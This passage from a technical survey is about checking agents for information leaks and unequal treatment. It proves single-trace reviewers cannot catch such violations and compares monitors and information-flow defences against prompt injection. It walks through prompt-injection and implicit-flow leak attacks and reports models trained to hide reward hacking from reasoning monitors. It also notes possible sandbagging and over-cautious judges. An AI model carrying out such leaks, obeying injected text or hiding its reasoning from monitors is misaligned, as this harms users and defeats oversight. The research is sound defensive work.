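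However, to decide what the colleague found out, we again have to compare runs. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) uses a standard definition of knowledge, in which an observer knows a fact on one run if the fact is true on every run she cannot distinguish from it. The colleague therefore knows about the interview only if the assistant never offers slot 11 without one. By this definition, an observer may not know a secret even when it appears in a message, as with the program that always prints 7.

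A rule against messages that contain a password still makes sense, because the recipient can try the password and see whether it works. This rule is stricter than one about what the recipient learns, and much easier to check. No comparable rule about content exists for the meeting slots, because every free slot is acceptable and the assistant has to offer one.

The same choice arises with loans and sycophancy. If the bank's criteria determine who qualifies, the judge can catch a wrongful rejection by comparing the decision with the criteria, without knowing what caused it. She can also mark an answer wrong if the model endorses a false claim. These checks on consequences fail where the policy leaves discretion, for instance when two applicants are borderline and either decision would be defensible. An agent could use that discretion to favour one religion for years without breaking the criteria.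 A requirement about dependence is therefore worth the extra work mainly where the policy allows more than one answer.

### When the transcript states a motive

Agents often write out their reasoning, but a single trace would not prove unequal treatment even if it contained the sentence "I am rejecting this applicant because of her religion".

The sentence does prove a violation of a different rule, "never give religion as a reason", which is an ordinary safety property. It doesn't prove that religion changed the decision, because the agent might have rejected the same applicant anyway. Written reasoning is also an unreliable account of what influenced a model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the multiple-choice examples in the prompt always had the correct option in the same position. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude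 1.0, then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and justified the choice in detail without mentioning the position. *Biases in the Blind Spot* is about biases of this type, which shift a model's decisions although the model never cites them as reasons.

These findings mostly concern motives that models leave out. They give good reason not to treat a clean transcript as proof of fairness, but weaker reason to doubt a motive that a model does state. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives an agent's admissions limited weight when checking whether it earned its answers in a test or copied them. Its audit traces each answer to a command the agent ran, a file it read or text it typed in. If the agent admits to copying and the audit has already found that the answer has no legitimate source, the admission confirms the finding. Otherwise, the admission only flags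 the run for closer review.

That audit can confirm an admission within one trace because a copied answer leaves other evidence in the log. A religious motive usually leaves no other evidence, so to check for one, an auditor would have to run the agent again with the applicant's religion changed.

### Does a single damaging act need a comparison?

Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction and then mails a customer list to a stranger. Showing that untrusted text changed the agent's actions requires comparing runs, but a single run is enough to show that the agent did serious harm. Alpay and Alpay treat a forbidden action or a leaked marker as sufficient evidence of a violation in the trace where it occurs. The rule against mailing customer lists to strangers is a safety property, and the agent broke it whether or not the page caused the action.

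The comparison also shows whether the web page caused the email. If the agent mails the list even after reading a harmless page, filtering web pages will not fix the problem. An investigator needs this information, but a monitor could have blocked the email without it.

Alpay and Alpay also warn that the absence of a marker or forbidden action does not show that an agent is secure. Untrusted text can influence an agent without making it do anything forbidden. For example, a hidden sentence on a shopping page might lead an agent to recommend one acceptable laptop instead of another. The user gets a working laptop at a fair price, and the trace contains an ordinary recommendation with sensible reasons. Only a comparison with a run without the hidden sentence could show that the page's author had changed the recommendation.

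## What a reviewer of one complete run can detect

A careful enough reviewer can catch every violation of a trace property by reading complete runs one at a time. She can do far less when the requirement compares runs, as the scheduling assistant's rule about purpose does. Pandey and colleagues prove that a reviewer who sees only one run and never raises a false alarm can never catch a violation of that rule.

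### The argument and its premises

A false alarm here means flagging a trace that a compliant system could have produced. The argument has three premises and two steps:

1. The reviewer's verdict depends only on the trace she is reading.
2. Every trace belongs to some compliant system.
3. She never raises a false alarm.
4. By premises 2 and 3, she never flags any trace.
5. She therefore passes every trace of a leaky system too, and misses the violation.

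Premise 2 holds because, for any trace, there is a constant-reply system that complies and can produce it.

Premise 1 describes what the reviewer sees, so the argument applies whether the reviewer is a person, a short program or the most capable language model. A designer who wants to catch violations has to give up premise 1 or premise 3. She can have the reviewer compare runs while the agent works, or audit the agent separately by giving it altered calendars. Otherwise, she has to accept false alarms.

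The argument is different for agents that sample their replies, because the rule for them concerns the probabilities of replies. Suppose the reviewer reads a run in which an assistant offers a morning slot. The run could come from an assistant that tosses a fair coin, or from the one that offers mornings with probability 0.6 or 0.4, depending on a hidden fact. If she flags the run, she is wrong about the first assistant, and if she passes it, she is wrong about the second.

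Pandey and colleagues construct such a pair of agents for any observation that can occur, so a reviewer who sees only one run cannot judge every agent correctly, whatever method she uses. Their theorem assumes that she cannot see the secret. The conclusion would hold even if she could, since both assistants can offer a morning slot whether the fact is true or false.

### Nine language models as judges

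Pandey and colleagues also tested nine language models on violations of the rule about purpose. They generated the violating runs with AL-SYNTH, a program that uses a logic solver to search for the shortest runs that pass every local check but violate the policy. They made ten scenarios by varying the slots, the hidden reason, the wording and the order of the runs, and tested each scenario three times. In each test, a model first judged the actions in the two runs one by one, then saw both runs together.

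| Judge | Blocked an action when judging one at a time | Caught the violation when shown both runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-max, Qwen3-30B | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

All nine judges blocked the action in all 30 tests when an injected instruction made the agent forward information to an outsider, so they were not simply approving everything. In another control, the assistant offered the same slot in both runs, so there was no violation. Kimi-K2.6 still blocked an action in one of those 30 tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in two. Kimi's three blocks on the violating runs therefore more likely reflect general caution than detection of the leak.

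A model that judges actions one at a time has less information than one that sees a complete run, but the theorem applies to both. The 30 tests repeat ten scenarios with the models at their most predictable setting, so they are less varied than 30 separate scenarios would be. Pandey and colleagues report no test in which the judges saw two compliant runs together, and a judge that flagged every pair would also score 30 out of 30 on paired runs.

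Pandey and colleagues surveyed six guardrail designs and found that none compares one run with another. They relied on the published descriptions and did not run the software.

A better single-run check can, however, stop a violation that shows within one run. In the calendar task, Qwen3-30B exceeded its disclosure cap in 22 of 60 runs without a guard and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the user's purpose, a difference that chance easily explains. A guard that kept a record of earlier disclosures and refused any action that would exceed the cap reduced the number to zero. It also blocked none of the 120 control runs, in which the agent had done nothing wrong.

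### How much false alarms help

Most real reviewers raise some false alarms, and Xu gives a limit on their balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violating runs that a reviewer flags and the share of compliant runs that she passes. A reviewer who flags everything, flags nothing or tosses a coin scores 50 percent.

Let P₁ be the distribution of traces from a leaky system and P₀ the distribution from a compliant one. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same trace. The limit is

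balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

The proof is short:

1. Let B be the set of traces that the reviewer flags. She flags a share P₁(B) of the leaky runs and passes a share 1 − P₀(B) of the compliant ones.
2. Her balanced accuracy is the average of these shares, which equals 1/2 + (P₁(B) − P₀(B))/2.
3. By the definition of total variation distance, P₁(B) − P₀(B) is at most TV.
4. A reviewer who decides partly at random is a mixture of reviewers who each have a fixed set B. Her balanced accuracy is an average of theirs, so it obeys the same limit.

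A reviewer reaches the limit if she flags exactly the traces that are more probable under P₁ than under P₀. Statisticians have long known this result, as Xu acknowledges. The new part is using it to measure how much of the available evidence a reviewer fails to use.

We can apply the limit to the assistant with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 by comparing it with a compliant assistant that follows a fair coin. Suppose the hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false.

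| Fact and offer | Leaky assistant | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| True, morning | 30% | 25% |
| True, afternoon | 20% | 25% |
| False, morning | 20% | 25% |
| False, afternoon | 30% | 25% |

A reviewer who sees only the offer can identify the assistant correctly at most 50 percent of the time, because both assistants offer mornings half the time. If she also sees the fact, she can use the first and last rows, each of which is five percentage points more likely with the leaky assistant. The total variation distance is then 0.1, which raises the limit to 55 percent. To reach it, she has to flag every run in those two rows, which catches 60 percent of the leaky runs but also flags half of the compliant ones. If she can tolerate false alarms on only 5 percent of compliant runs, she can flag just one in ten of the runs in those rows, which catches 6 percent of the leaky ones.

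So the total variation distance limits how much giving up premise 3 helps. If the distance is zero, a reviewer flags the same share of leaky and compliant runs whatever she does. For example, if she blocked every message sent after the assistant reads the calendar, she would stop every leak but also every legitimate proposal, so her balanced accuracy would still be 50 percent.

A longer run can raise the limit, to about 79 percent if the run contains 65 independent offers and the reviewer knows the fact. This figure assumes that the fair coin is the only compliant alternative. It does not hold against the compliant assistant that offers mornings 60 percent of the time regardless of the fact.

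The impossibility argument covers every system that could have produced a trace, and at least one of them is always compliant. The limit is consistent with this because it compares only two particular distributions, which may differ enough for a reviewer to guess well which one produced the trace. Xu warns against taking the impossibility argument to mean that the total variation distance is always zero.

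### Evidence that models did not use

Xu used leakage between customers to test how close language models come to the limit. The reviewer sees a customer ask for a piece of personal information and the value the assistant gives in reply. In a leak, that value belongs to another customer.

The test covers 40 kinds of information, each with a list of four interchangeable values. Xu creates an undetectable leak by drawing two values from the same list and tossing a coin to decide which belongs to the customer and which to another customer. Each value is equally likely to appear in a compliant run or a leaky one, so the total variation distance between the two kinds of run is zero. To make some leaks detectable, Xu takes the other customer's value from the wrong list, so that, for example, a blood type appears as an address. The share of leaks made this way equals the total variation distance,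 so the best possible score is known in advance.

At a distance of zero, all nine models scored about 50 percent, the best possible score. When every leak was a value of the wrong kind, a 20-line program that looked up the value in the right list scored 100 percent, while the models averaged 60.9 percent and the best reached 70 percent.

Much of this shortfall came from the instructions. Under the original prompt, the models judged only whether the reply was safe to release. For the seven models that took both tests, adding an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that many of the models could recognise a blood type but had not checked for one. The remaining 16-point shortfall is unexplained. When the leaks were undetectable, the same instruction left the models at chance, as the limit requires.

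A reviewer sometimes fails because she lacks the knowledge to recognise the evidence. In one control, the leaked values were ones Xu had designated in advance from the correct list. Someone who knew the designated values could have scored 100 percent, but nothing about them looked unusual. The models averaged 49.8 percent, and reading more carefully would not have improved their score. Xu therefore distinguishes between evidence missing from the trace, evidence the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise, and evidence she could recognise but doesn't use.

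### A second run and a rule for comparing it

Xu then returned to the undetectable leaks and varied what the models received. All nine models judged cases from one run and from two runs that had the same request but different data for the other customer. They did so with and without an explicit rule to block the reply if the stated value differed between the runs. In a separate test, six models received the customer's own stored value instead of a second run. The table gives average balanced accuracy.

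| What the model received | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining the second run did not help because the models could not predict it. Their imagined value matched the real one 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among the four values. In 62 percent of cases, they repeated the value they had already seen. The comparison rule then required approval, and they almost always approved. When they invented a different value, the rule required them to block, but they did so only 15 percent of the time.

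When Xu gave the models the option to answer "cannot verify", which was always correct for these cases, they chose it only 12.6 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98 percent of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81 percent of the compliant replies.

The requirement "state this customer's own value" is a trace property, so a reviewer who has the customer's record can check it. The bottom row of the table is therefore consistent with the impossibility argument. Even so, the models needed the rule to make full use of the record, and one scored 49 percent without the rule.

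Xu repeated the test for sycophancy, using only runs where the model's verdict agreed with the user's opinion. Honest and sycophantic models so chosen produced identical transcripts. Reviewers averaged 49.6 percent when shown one run and 50.2 percent when they imagined the user holding the opposite opinion.

### A clue in the first benchmark

Test writers can easily leave a clue by mistake. In the first version of the benchmark, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand and asked two language models to check that nobody could recognise a leak from one reply. The models approved all 40 pairs, but in 25 of the 28 that could be ordered, the other customer's value was the larger, later or higher-ranking one. If neither value were more likely to be larger, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 100,000. A reviewer could therefore beat chance by blocking large values, without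 reading the request.

Three findings did not hold after the correction. For instance, models with access to the stored value had seemed to score 90 percent without a rule, but they had partly relied on the value's size. Their score fell to 68.2 percent once that clue was removed. Xu now makes the two kinds of run indistinguishable by construction and recommends the same for other tests of this type.

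Even the corrected figures may not generalize. The nine models, which range from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are older than the judges that Pandey and colleagues tested. Newer models may use more of the evidence in a trace, but they still cannot exceed 50 percent when the total variation distance is zero. Both studies use synthetic tasks, so they do not measure how often real agents leak in these ways or how visible those leaks are.

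### Do real leaks leave clues?

One could object that undetectable leaks are an artifact of laboratory experiments. Accidental leaks often produce visible errors. For example, a service that mixes up its customers' records will sometimes show a blood type where an address should be. The limit on accuracy supports this objection, since it allows a perfect score whenever leaky runs look different from compliant ones. Reviewing single runs is worthwhile for such leaks, and there seems to be plenty of room to improve it.

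*Claw-Eval* (2026) compared a language model judge with a grader that also ran fixed checks on agents' tool calls. Across more than 2,000 traces, the judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When it was also given the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two extra false alarms. The grader did better because it ran the checks. Xu's models similarly needed an explicit rule even when they had the right information.

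A poorly chosen scoring form can have a similar effect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The agent's built-in judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people confirmed by reading all the transcripts in the test set. The judge's form covered the customer's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation, but had no category for losing track of an order or skipping a required confirmation.

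In other cases, the evidence is in the run but the reviewer does not see it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on a simulated support desk. A judge given only the customer's goal and the final reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged, whichever model did the judging. Showing the judge the agent's intermediate steps removes that obstacle.

These failures mostly concern requirements that a single trace can break. Better instructions, fixed checks and fuller logs can help with them. These measures can also help when dependence on a secret produces something odd, but not when every reply looks normal. Fairoze and colleagues decoded lists of random numbers that contained nothing a reader would question, and an attacker who can choose how information leaks has good reason to choose an ordinary-looking reply.

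### When the transcript includes reasoning

The agent's written reasoning might provide evidence that the rest of the run lacks. If the scheduling assistant writes that it chose slot 11 because of the interview, the reviewer has good reason to investigate, although the sentence is not proof, just as a stated motive for rejecting a loan applicant is not. But leaky assistants may write such sentences more often than compliant ones, which would increase the total variation distance and therefore the accuracy a reviewer can reach.

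How much a reviewer can learn from one complete run depends on how often models mention what influenced them. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Its reasoning contained words related to the hint in about 88 percent of these cases, but its visible answer did so in only 33 percent. In 12 percent, neither did. The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning usually mentioned the hint, but none of its 819 visible answers did.

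These figures support giving reviewers the reasoning as well as the answer, but they probably overstate how often the reasoning reveals the cause. Young searched for keywords, and words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" can appear for unrelated reasons. A model can also mention a hint without being influenced by it, and some of these models might have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint. Finding out whether the hint changed the answer requires asking the question again without it.

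In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI study influence by running tasks with and without a change, such as a hint, and measuring how the agent's behaviour differs. They then test whether a monitor can recognise the influence from the agent's output. Across all their tests, which also cover other kinds of misbehaviour, monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the actions and final answers. Giving a weak monitor more computing time to reason also improved its results.

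A single run that includes reasoning can contain useful evidence of influence. But Guan and colleagues needed both groups of runs to establish that influence, and even then they could not label every run. In one test, they told the agent that nobody would deploy it if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. If it then gave a wrong answer without explaining why, they could not tell whether it had failed deliberately or by mistake.

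Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove that a model's reasoning can improve the best possible monitor only if it contains information about the monitored behaviour that the prompt lacks. Training can remove that information. The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems and wrongly accepted any negative number as correct. They also rewarded the model when a monitor found nothing suspicious in its reasoning. The model learned to write convincing reasoning and then give an answer that exploited the error.

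The value of written reasoning can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and The Stack quotes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning from its model card. However, OpenAI says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors.

### Could a stronger reviewer do better?

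A more capable reviewer can come closer to the limit on accuracy but cannot exceed it. It is unclear how much capability matters below the limit. Xu found no clear relationship between a model's general capability and its use of the available evidence, but tested only nine models, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Capability probably matters more when the reviewer has two runs to compare. When Pandey and colleagues showed judges pairs of runs, Llama-4-Maverick caught only 17 of the 30 violations, while the other eight judges caught them all.

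A reviewer could also know more about the agent. Suppose she reads the scheduling assistant's code and finds an instruction to offer slot 11 whenever the busy slot holds an interview, and slot 10 otherwise. She can then prove a violation from the code and trace A, or from the code alone, because she can work out from the code what would happen in other runs. This is consistent with the impossibility argument, since premise 1 requires her verdict to depend only on the trace.

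In *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) develop this idea for ordinary programs. Their monitor observes a program run and also uses an approximate description of the other runs the program could produce, so it can detect some violations that no collection of observed runs could prove, such as the absence of a required run. They applied it to a rule that a program should collect only the data it needs. Because the description is approximate, the monitor sometimes returns an inconclusive verdict.

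A sufficiently capable reviewer might instead predict what the agent would do with a different secret. A reliable prediction would serve the same purpose as a second run, but the models in Xu's experiment predicted much worse than chance. A copy of the agent would give better predictions. Anwar and colleagues similarly point out that when an agent disguises its reasoning, a monitor that uses the agent's own model to predict its output avoids errors from misunderstanding how the reasoning leads to that output. But the most direct way for a reviewer with such a copy to learn what the assistant would offer with a different calendar is to run the assistant again with that calendar.

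## Preventing leaks within a run, and what that costs

A mechanism that sees only one run can still prevent leaks by enforcing a trace property stricter than the real requirement, but it will raise false alarms. For example, an assistant that obeys the rule "always offer the earliest free slot" cannot reveal the reason for a busy slot. But the rule also forbids an assistant that always offers the latest free slot, even though that assistant would leak nothing either.

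A trace property Q guarantees noninterference by itself only if it allows only one public output for each public input. If Q allowed two traces with the same public input but different public outputs, a system consisting of those two traces would satisfy Q but violate noninterference. Few useful agents could work under such a rule, since most emails, for example, have many good replies.

Information-flow control is less rigid because it adds information to the trace. A tracker labels each piece of data, and the rule becomes "no data with a secret label goes to a public destination", which a monitor can check in one run. The rule alone doesn't prevent leaks, because if the tracker labelled everything public, the monitor would never block a message. Someone also has to prove that, in every run, anything labelled public would have been the same with a different secret. This proof compares runs,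 but it only has to be done once, and the monitor can then check each run on its own.

### Labels on the scheduling assistant

Tracking data by labels is known as taint tracking. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, use labels with two parts. Confidentiality records how secret a value is, and integrity records how trustworthy its source is. When the agent computes a value from two others, the tracker combines their labels:

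(c₁, i₁) combined with (c₂, i₂) = (the more secret of c₁ and c₂, the less trusted of i₁ and i₂)

Before each tool call, the system combines the labels of all the arguments. The combined label must not mark the data as more secret than the tool may receive or less trusted than the tool requires.

Here is how a tracker of this kind would label one run of the scheduling assistant.

| Step | Value | Label |
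|---|---|---|
| Request | "Find a time for a team meeting" | Public, trusted |
| Collect | Calendar entries with their reasons | Secret, trusted |
| Aggregate | List of free and busy slots | Secret by the combining rule, public by the stated exception |
| Report | Slot 10, copied from the list | Public, trusted |
| Check | A message to colleagues, who may receive public data | Allowed |

The combining rule alone would make the list of free and busy slots secret, because the assistant computes it from the calendar. The list is public because the user's permission to share her availability creates an exception to that rule. If the assistant had attached the calendar itself, the check would have blocked the message.

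Labels depend on where data came from, not on what it looks like. A paraphrase of the calendar keeps the secret label, so the check stops a message containing it even if a reader might not recognise the source. A public value keeps its public label even if it equals the secret.

### Copied data and choices

An explicit flow copies secret data into an output or computes the output from it. An implicit flow passes information through the choice of action. Suppose the assistant follows this instruction:

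if the busy slot holds an interview, offer slot 11; otherwise offer slot 10

Both slot numbers come from the public list, so a tracker that follows only copied data labels either offer public and lets it through, even though the offer reveals the reason for the busy slot. As Pandey and colleagues note, the tracker misses this leak because no labelled value reaches the output.

While a program carries out an instruction that depends on a condition, a tracker can also add the condition's label to everything the program computes or sends. Both offers are then labeled secret, so the check blocks them.

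This works well for ordinary code, where the tracker can see each condition and the instructions that depend on it. A language model has no such visible conditions, and any word it writes may depend on anything in its input, so the tracker has to give each reply the label of the most secret item the model has read. Since the scheduling assistant starts by reading the calendar, everything it writes afterwards is labelled secret. The exception for the free and busy slots does not help, because it covers the list but not the model's choice from it. The check would block both an assistant that always offers the earliest slot and one that chooses by the reason. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a tracker that follows choices must reject nearly every disclosure after the agent has read something it may not use.

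Ignoring what an assistant's choices reveal is dangerous too. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on personal assistants that uses an implicit flow. The attacker fills a shared page with true and invented statements about somebody's health, then asks the assistant to delete those that do not match its records. The assistant writes nothing sensitive, but it leaves only the true statements on the page. The attack revealed 75.6 percent of the sensitive items when the assistant's prompt contained detailed privacy instructions.

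### Fides and CaMeL

Two systems from 2025 applied these ideas to AI agents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues introduced Fides in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, and Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Both mainly target prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text that it should only read.

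In both, a privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads that text and returns values, such as a date or an amount, but cannot call tools. An instruction hidden in a web page can therefore corrupt a value but cannot add a step to the plan.

Fides and CaMeL add labels in different ways. According to Girrens and Wang, Fides keeps a label for the planner's context that combines the labels of everything the planner has seen. It checks each tool call against this label and the labels of the arguments, and blocks calls that break the tool's policy. Shim and colleagues claim that the model itself does all the enforcement in Fides, but that would be hard to reconcile with the theorem that accompanies the system. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program that an interpreter runs. Each value carries a record of where it came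 from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy about these records.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares the guarantees of Fides and CaMeL. Fides has a noninterference theorem, but only for one fixed way of alternating between planning and tool calls. Its guarantee for secrets covers copied data but not choices, so it does not rule out a leak like the one through the meeting slot. CaMeL tracks choices and allows any program the planner writes, but it has no comparable theorem.

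A careful design can still leak if no theorem rules the leak out. Garby and colleagues found a kind of leak in CaMeL that computer scientists first described in 1974. It uses two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, which both start out true and public. The account balance is secret.

| Instruction | If the balance is high | If the balance is low |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is high, set *tmp* to false | *tmp* becomes false and secret | Skipped, so *tmp* stays true and public |
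| If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false | Skipped, so *rich* stays true and public | *rich* becomes false and stays public |
| If *rich* is true, send an email | Sends the email | Sends nothing |

Anyone waiting for the email learns whether the balance is high, even though *rich* is labeled public in both runs. When the balance is high, *rich* depends on the secret because an instruction did not run. CaMeL raises a label only when it executes an instruction, so it misses this dependence, whose evidence is in the other run.

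A second leak lies outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. If a policy blocks a program, a loop lets the planner try again. Whether the policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Because nothing tracks the loop, an attacker who can keep it going can extract the whole secret.

### A noninterference theorem for agent programs

To rule out such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation updates it. A conversation with a model also has a label, which combines the labels of all the messages sent in it. The model's replies, including any code it writes for the agent to run, inherit this label.

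LLMbda deals with skipped instructions by stopping the program. In one example, a program tells the model to remember that x is false and then, if a secret is true, tries to tell it to set x to true. The interpreter stops the program at the second message because the conversation was public and the decision to add to it depended on the secret. Stopping can still reveal one bit, since it happens only if the secret is true.

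The theorem allows for this. Fix two secrets, and let μ and ν give the probabilities of the results an observer can see under each of them. These probabilities can add up to less than one, because some runs stop early or never end. The theorem states that there is a third list of probabilities ω, which adds up to at most one, such that for every visible result r

μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r)

If all runs finish, μ and ν each sum to one, so both must equal ω. The secret then makes no difference to what the observer sees, which is the probabilistic form of noninterference.

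The proof shows how rules for a single run can lead to a guarantee about pairs of runs:

1. Imagine a modified interpreter that skips a computation as soon as its label becomes too secret for the observer, and puts a blank value in its place.
2. Skipping can turn a run that stops into a run that finishes, but it never makes a visible result less likely. So every visible result is at least as probable as before.
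3. The modified interpreter never uses the secret, so it produces the same probabilities under both secrets. Call them ω.
4. By step 2, ω is at least as large as μ and ν for every result.

The theorem is weaker when many runs stop before finishing. For example, suppose a program tosses a public coin, stops if the coin differs from a secret bit, and otherwise prints the coin. It prints the secret half the time and nothing otherwise. Taking ω to be one half for each result satisfies the theorem, even though every printed result reveals the secret. Garby and colleagues prove that half the sum of the differences between μ and ν is at most the average probability that a run fails to finish. An operator who wants strong secrecy therefore has to keep failures rare and control how often the agent may retry.

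Computer-checked proofs cover the same interpreter that runs the agent. They hold whatever the model replies, as long as programmers label every data source correctly and put a check in every tool that can send data out.

### Labels that last between requests

Many agents store results for later, so a label is of little use if it disappears when the request ends. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker has put their own account number in the invoice, the danger appears only on Tuesday, when the agent uses the stored number.

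The SPA system stores each result with its label. When Tuesday's request arrives, the planner receives a description of the stored item, such as "details of the Acme invoice", but not its contents. If the plan uses the item, it keeps its original label. The account number is therefore still untrusted, so the system blocks it from being passed to a payment tool that requires trusted data.

SPA also checks plans before they run. The planner writes a complete plan in a language with only six kinds of step, and the checker follows the labels through every branch, including those the run may skip. The rest of the plan cannot use a variable set inside a branch, which rules out the trick with *tmp* and *rich*. A rejection depends on the plan and the labels, not on the secret values, whereas stopping a program halfway can reveal something about those values.

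### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these systems with AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with injected instructions in some of the data. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks on and off. Girrens and Wang ran SPA the same way on all four groups of tasks, and on a version of the benchmark that splits each task into several requests.

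| System and model | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% | 0.4% | 0% |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 38% | 1.0% | 0% |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano, single requests | 53% | 29% | 0.4% | 0% |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano, several requests | 63% | 35% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The checks reduced the number of tasks each system completed by almost half. With SPA on single requests, the checker rejected about 53 percent of runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that requires trusted data. Ordinary work often requires this, as when an agent has to take the amount of a payment from the bill.

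The checks seem to add little protection in return, because separating planning from reading already stops most injected instructions. That is partly due to the benchmark, where many attacks need a tool that the original plan never uses. In the banking tasks, 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack are like this. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that their attacks are a weak test of cases where data stays harmless until a later request. SPA's 0.2 percent attack success rate includes two runs in which the checker rejected the plan but AgentDojo still counted the attack as successful.

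The table is even less informative about implicit flows. AgentDojo scores an attack by whether the attacker reached a goal in that run, so it would miss a leak in which the assistant's choice of slot depends on a secret. The banking figures for CaMeL are also imprecise, since they come from 16 tasks repeated three times, and some of the attack runs did not finish.

Better design can recover some of the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda called Randori, which completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on. Its planner first tries each plan on an invented bank account, where all data is harmless. The planner can correct its mistakes there without any information from the real data, so it does not need a retry loop like CaMeL's. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. However, Randori's success depends partly on exceptions,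 and both successful attacks used one.

### The risk in every exception

Randori's planner can declare in advance that it will treat a particular untrusted value as trusted. With Qwen3.7-plus, removing this ability lowered the share of completed tasks from 75 to 63 percent. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels offered no protection because the plan had declared the file trustworthy. A separate theorem in LLMbda limits the damage by proving that declaring data trustworthy can never make secret data public.

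Some exceptions allow a value through because it can carry little information. For example, an agent might sort an untrusted email into one of eight categories and use the category in its reply. Whoever wrote the email can then influence the reply by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Fides offers such an exception for yes-or-no values and short lists of options, although its evaluation did not use it.

If this exception applied to secrets, it would permit the scheduling assistant's leak. A choice between slots 10 and 11 carries at most one bit, and that bit is enough to reveal the interview. Someone reviewing a single run also cannot tell an intended release from a leak of the same size.

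Another approach lets a second model decide each case. FlowSeal, the defence that Shim and colleagues propose, intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data. The interceptor is ordinary code outside the agent's model, so an attacker cannot persuade the agent to bypass it. It tracks which protected records the agent has read. If a message is addressed to somebody the owner has not approved, a separate model compares the message with those records and outputs "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

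With FlowSeal, the deletion attack revealed 2.3 percent of the sensitive items instead of 75.6 percent. The agent completed 72.4 percent of harmless requests, close to the 75.9 percent of the best alternative, which leaked far more. This balance depends on the second model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that allows every message, leakage in another of their attacks rose from 0.5 to 24.9 percent. When they replaced it with a rule that blocks every message to unapproved recipients, the agent completed no harmless requests, partly because nobody in the test answered its requests for permission. But this result also shows how little a personal assistant can do if everything it writes inherits the label of what it has read.

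FlowSeal can be too cautious even when the owner agrees. In a test where the owner always gave permission if asked, the agent delivered 32.7 percent of the information it was allowed to share with FlowSeal, compared with 61 to 86 percent with the other defences.

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unapproved recipient unless the second model makes a mistake. But that model reviews only a single run, so it cannot reliably recognise a leak like the one through the meeting slot.

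### Comparing the agent with its own plan

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, avoids writing exceptions by asking whether the agent leaks more than its task requires. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text.

An agent leaks a pair of secrets if the attacker can send the same content in two runs, one with each secret, and observe different results. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also leaks every pair that the agent leaks. The attacker may need to send the reference agent different content to get the same information.

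Suppose an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who injects "send your calendar" gains nothing, because an ordinary meeting request would also have gotten the calendar. The assistant violates noninterference but is relatively secure against this injection. If the attacker writes "also include the password reset code" and the assistant obeys, it is not relatively secure, because no meeting request makes the reference agent send the code.

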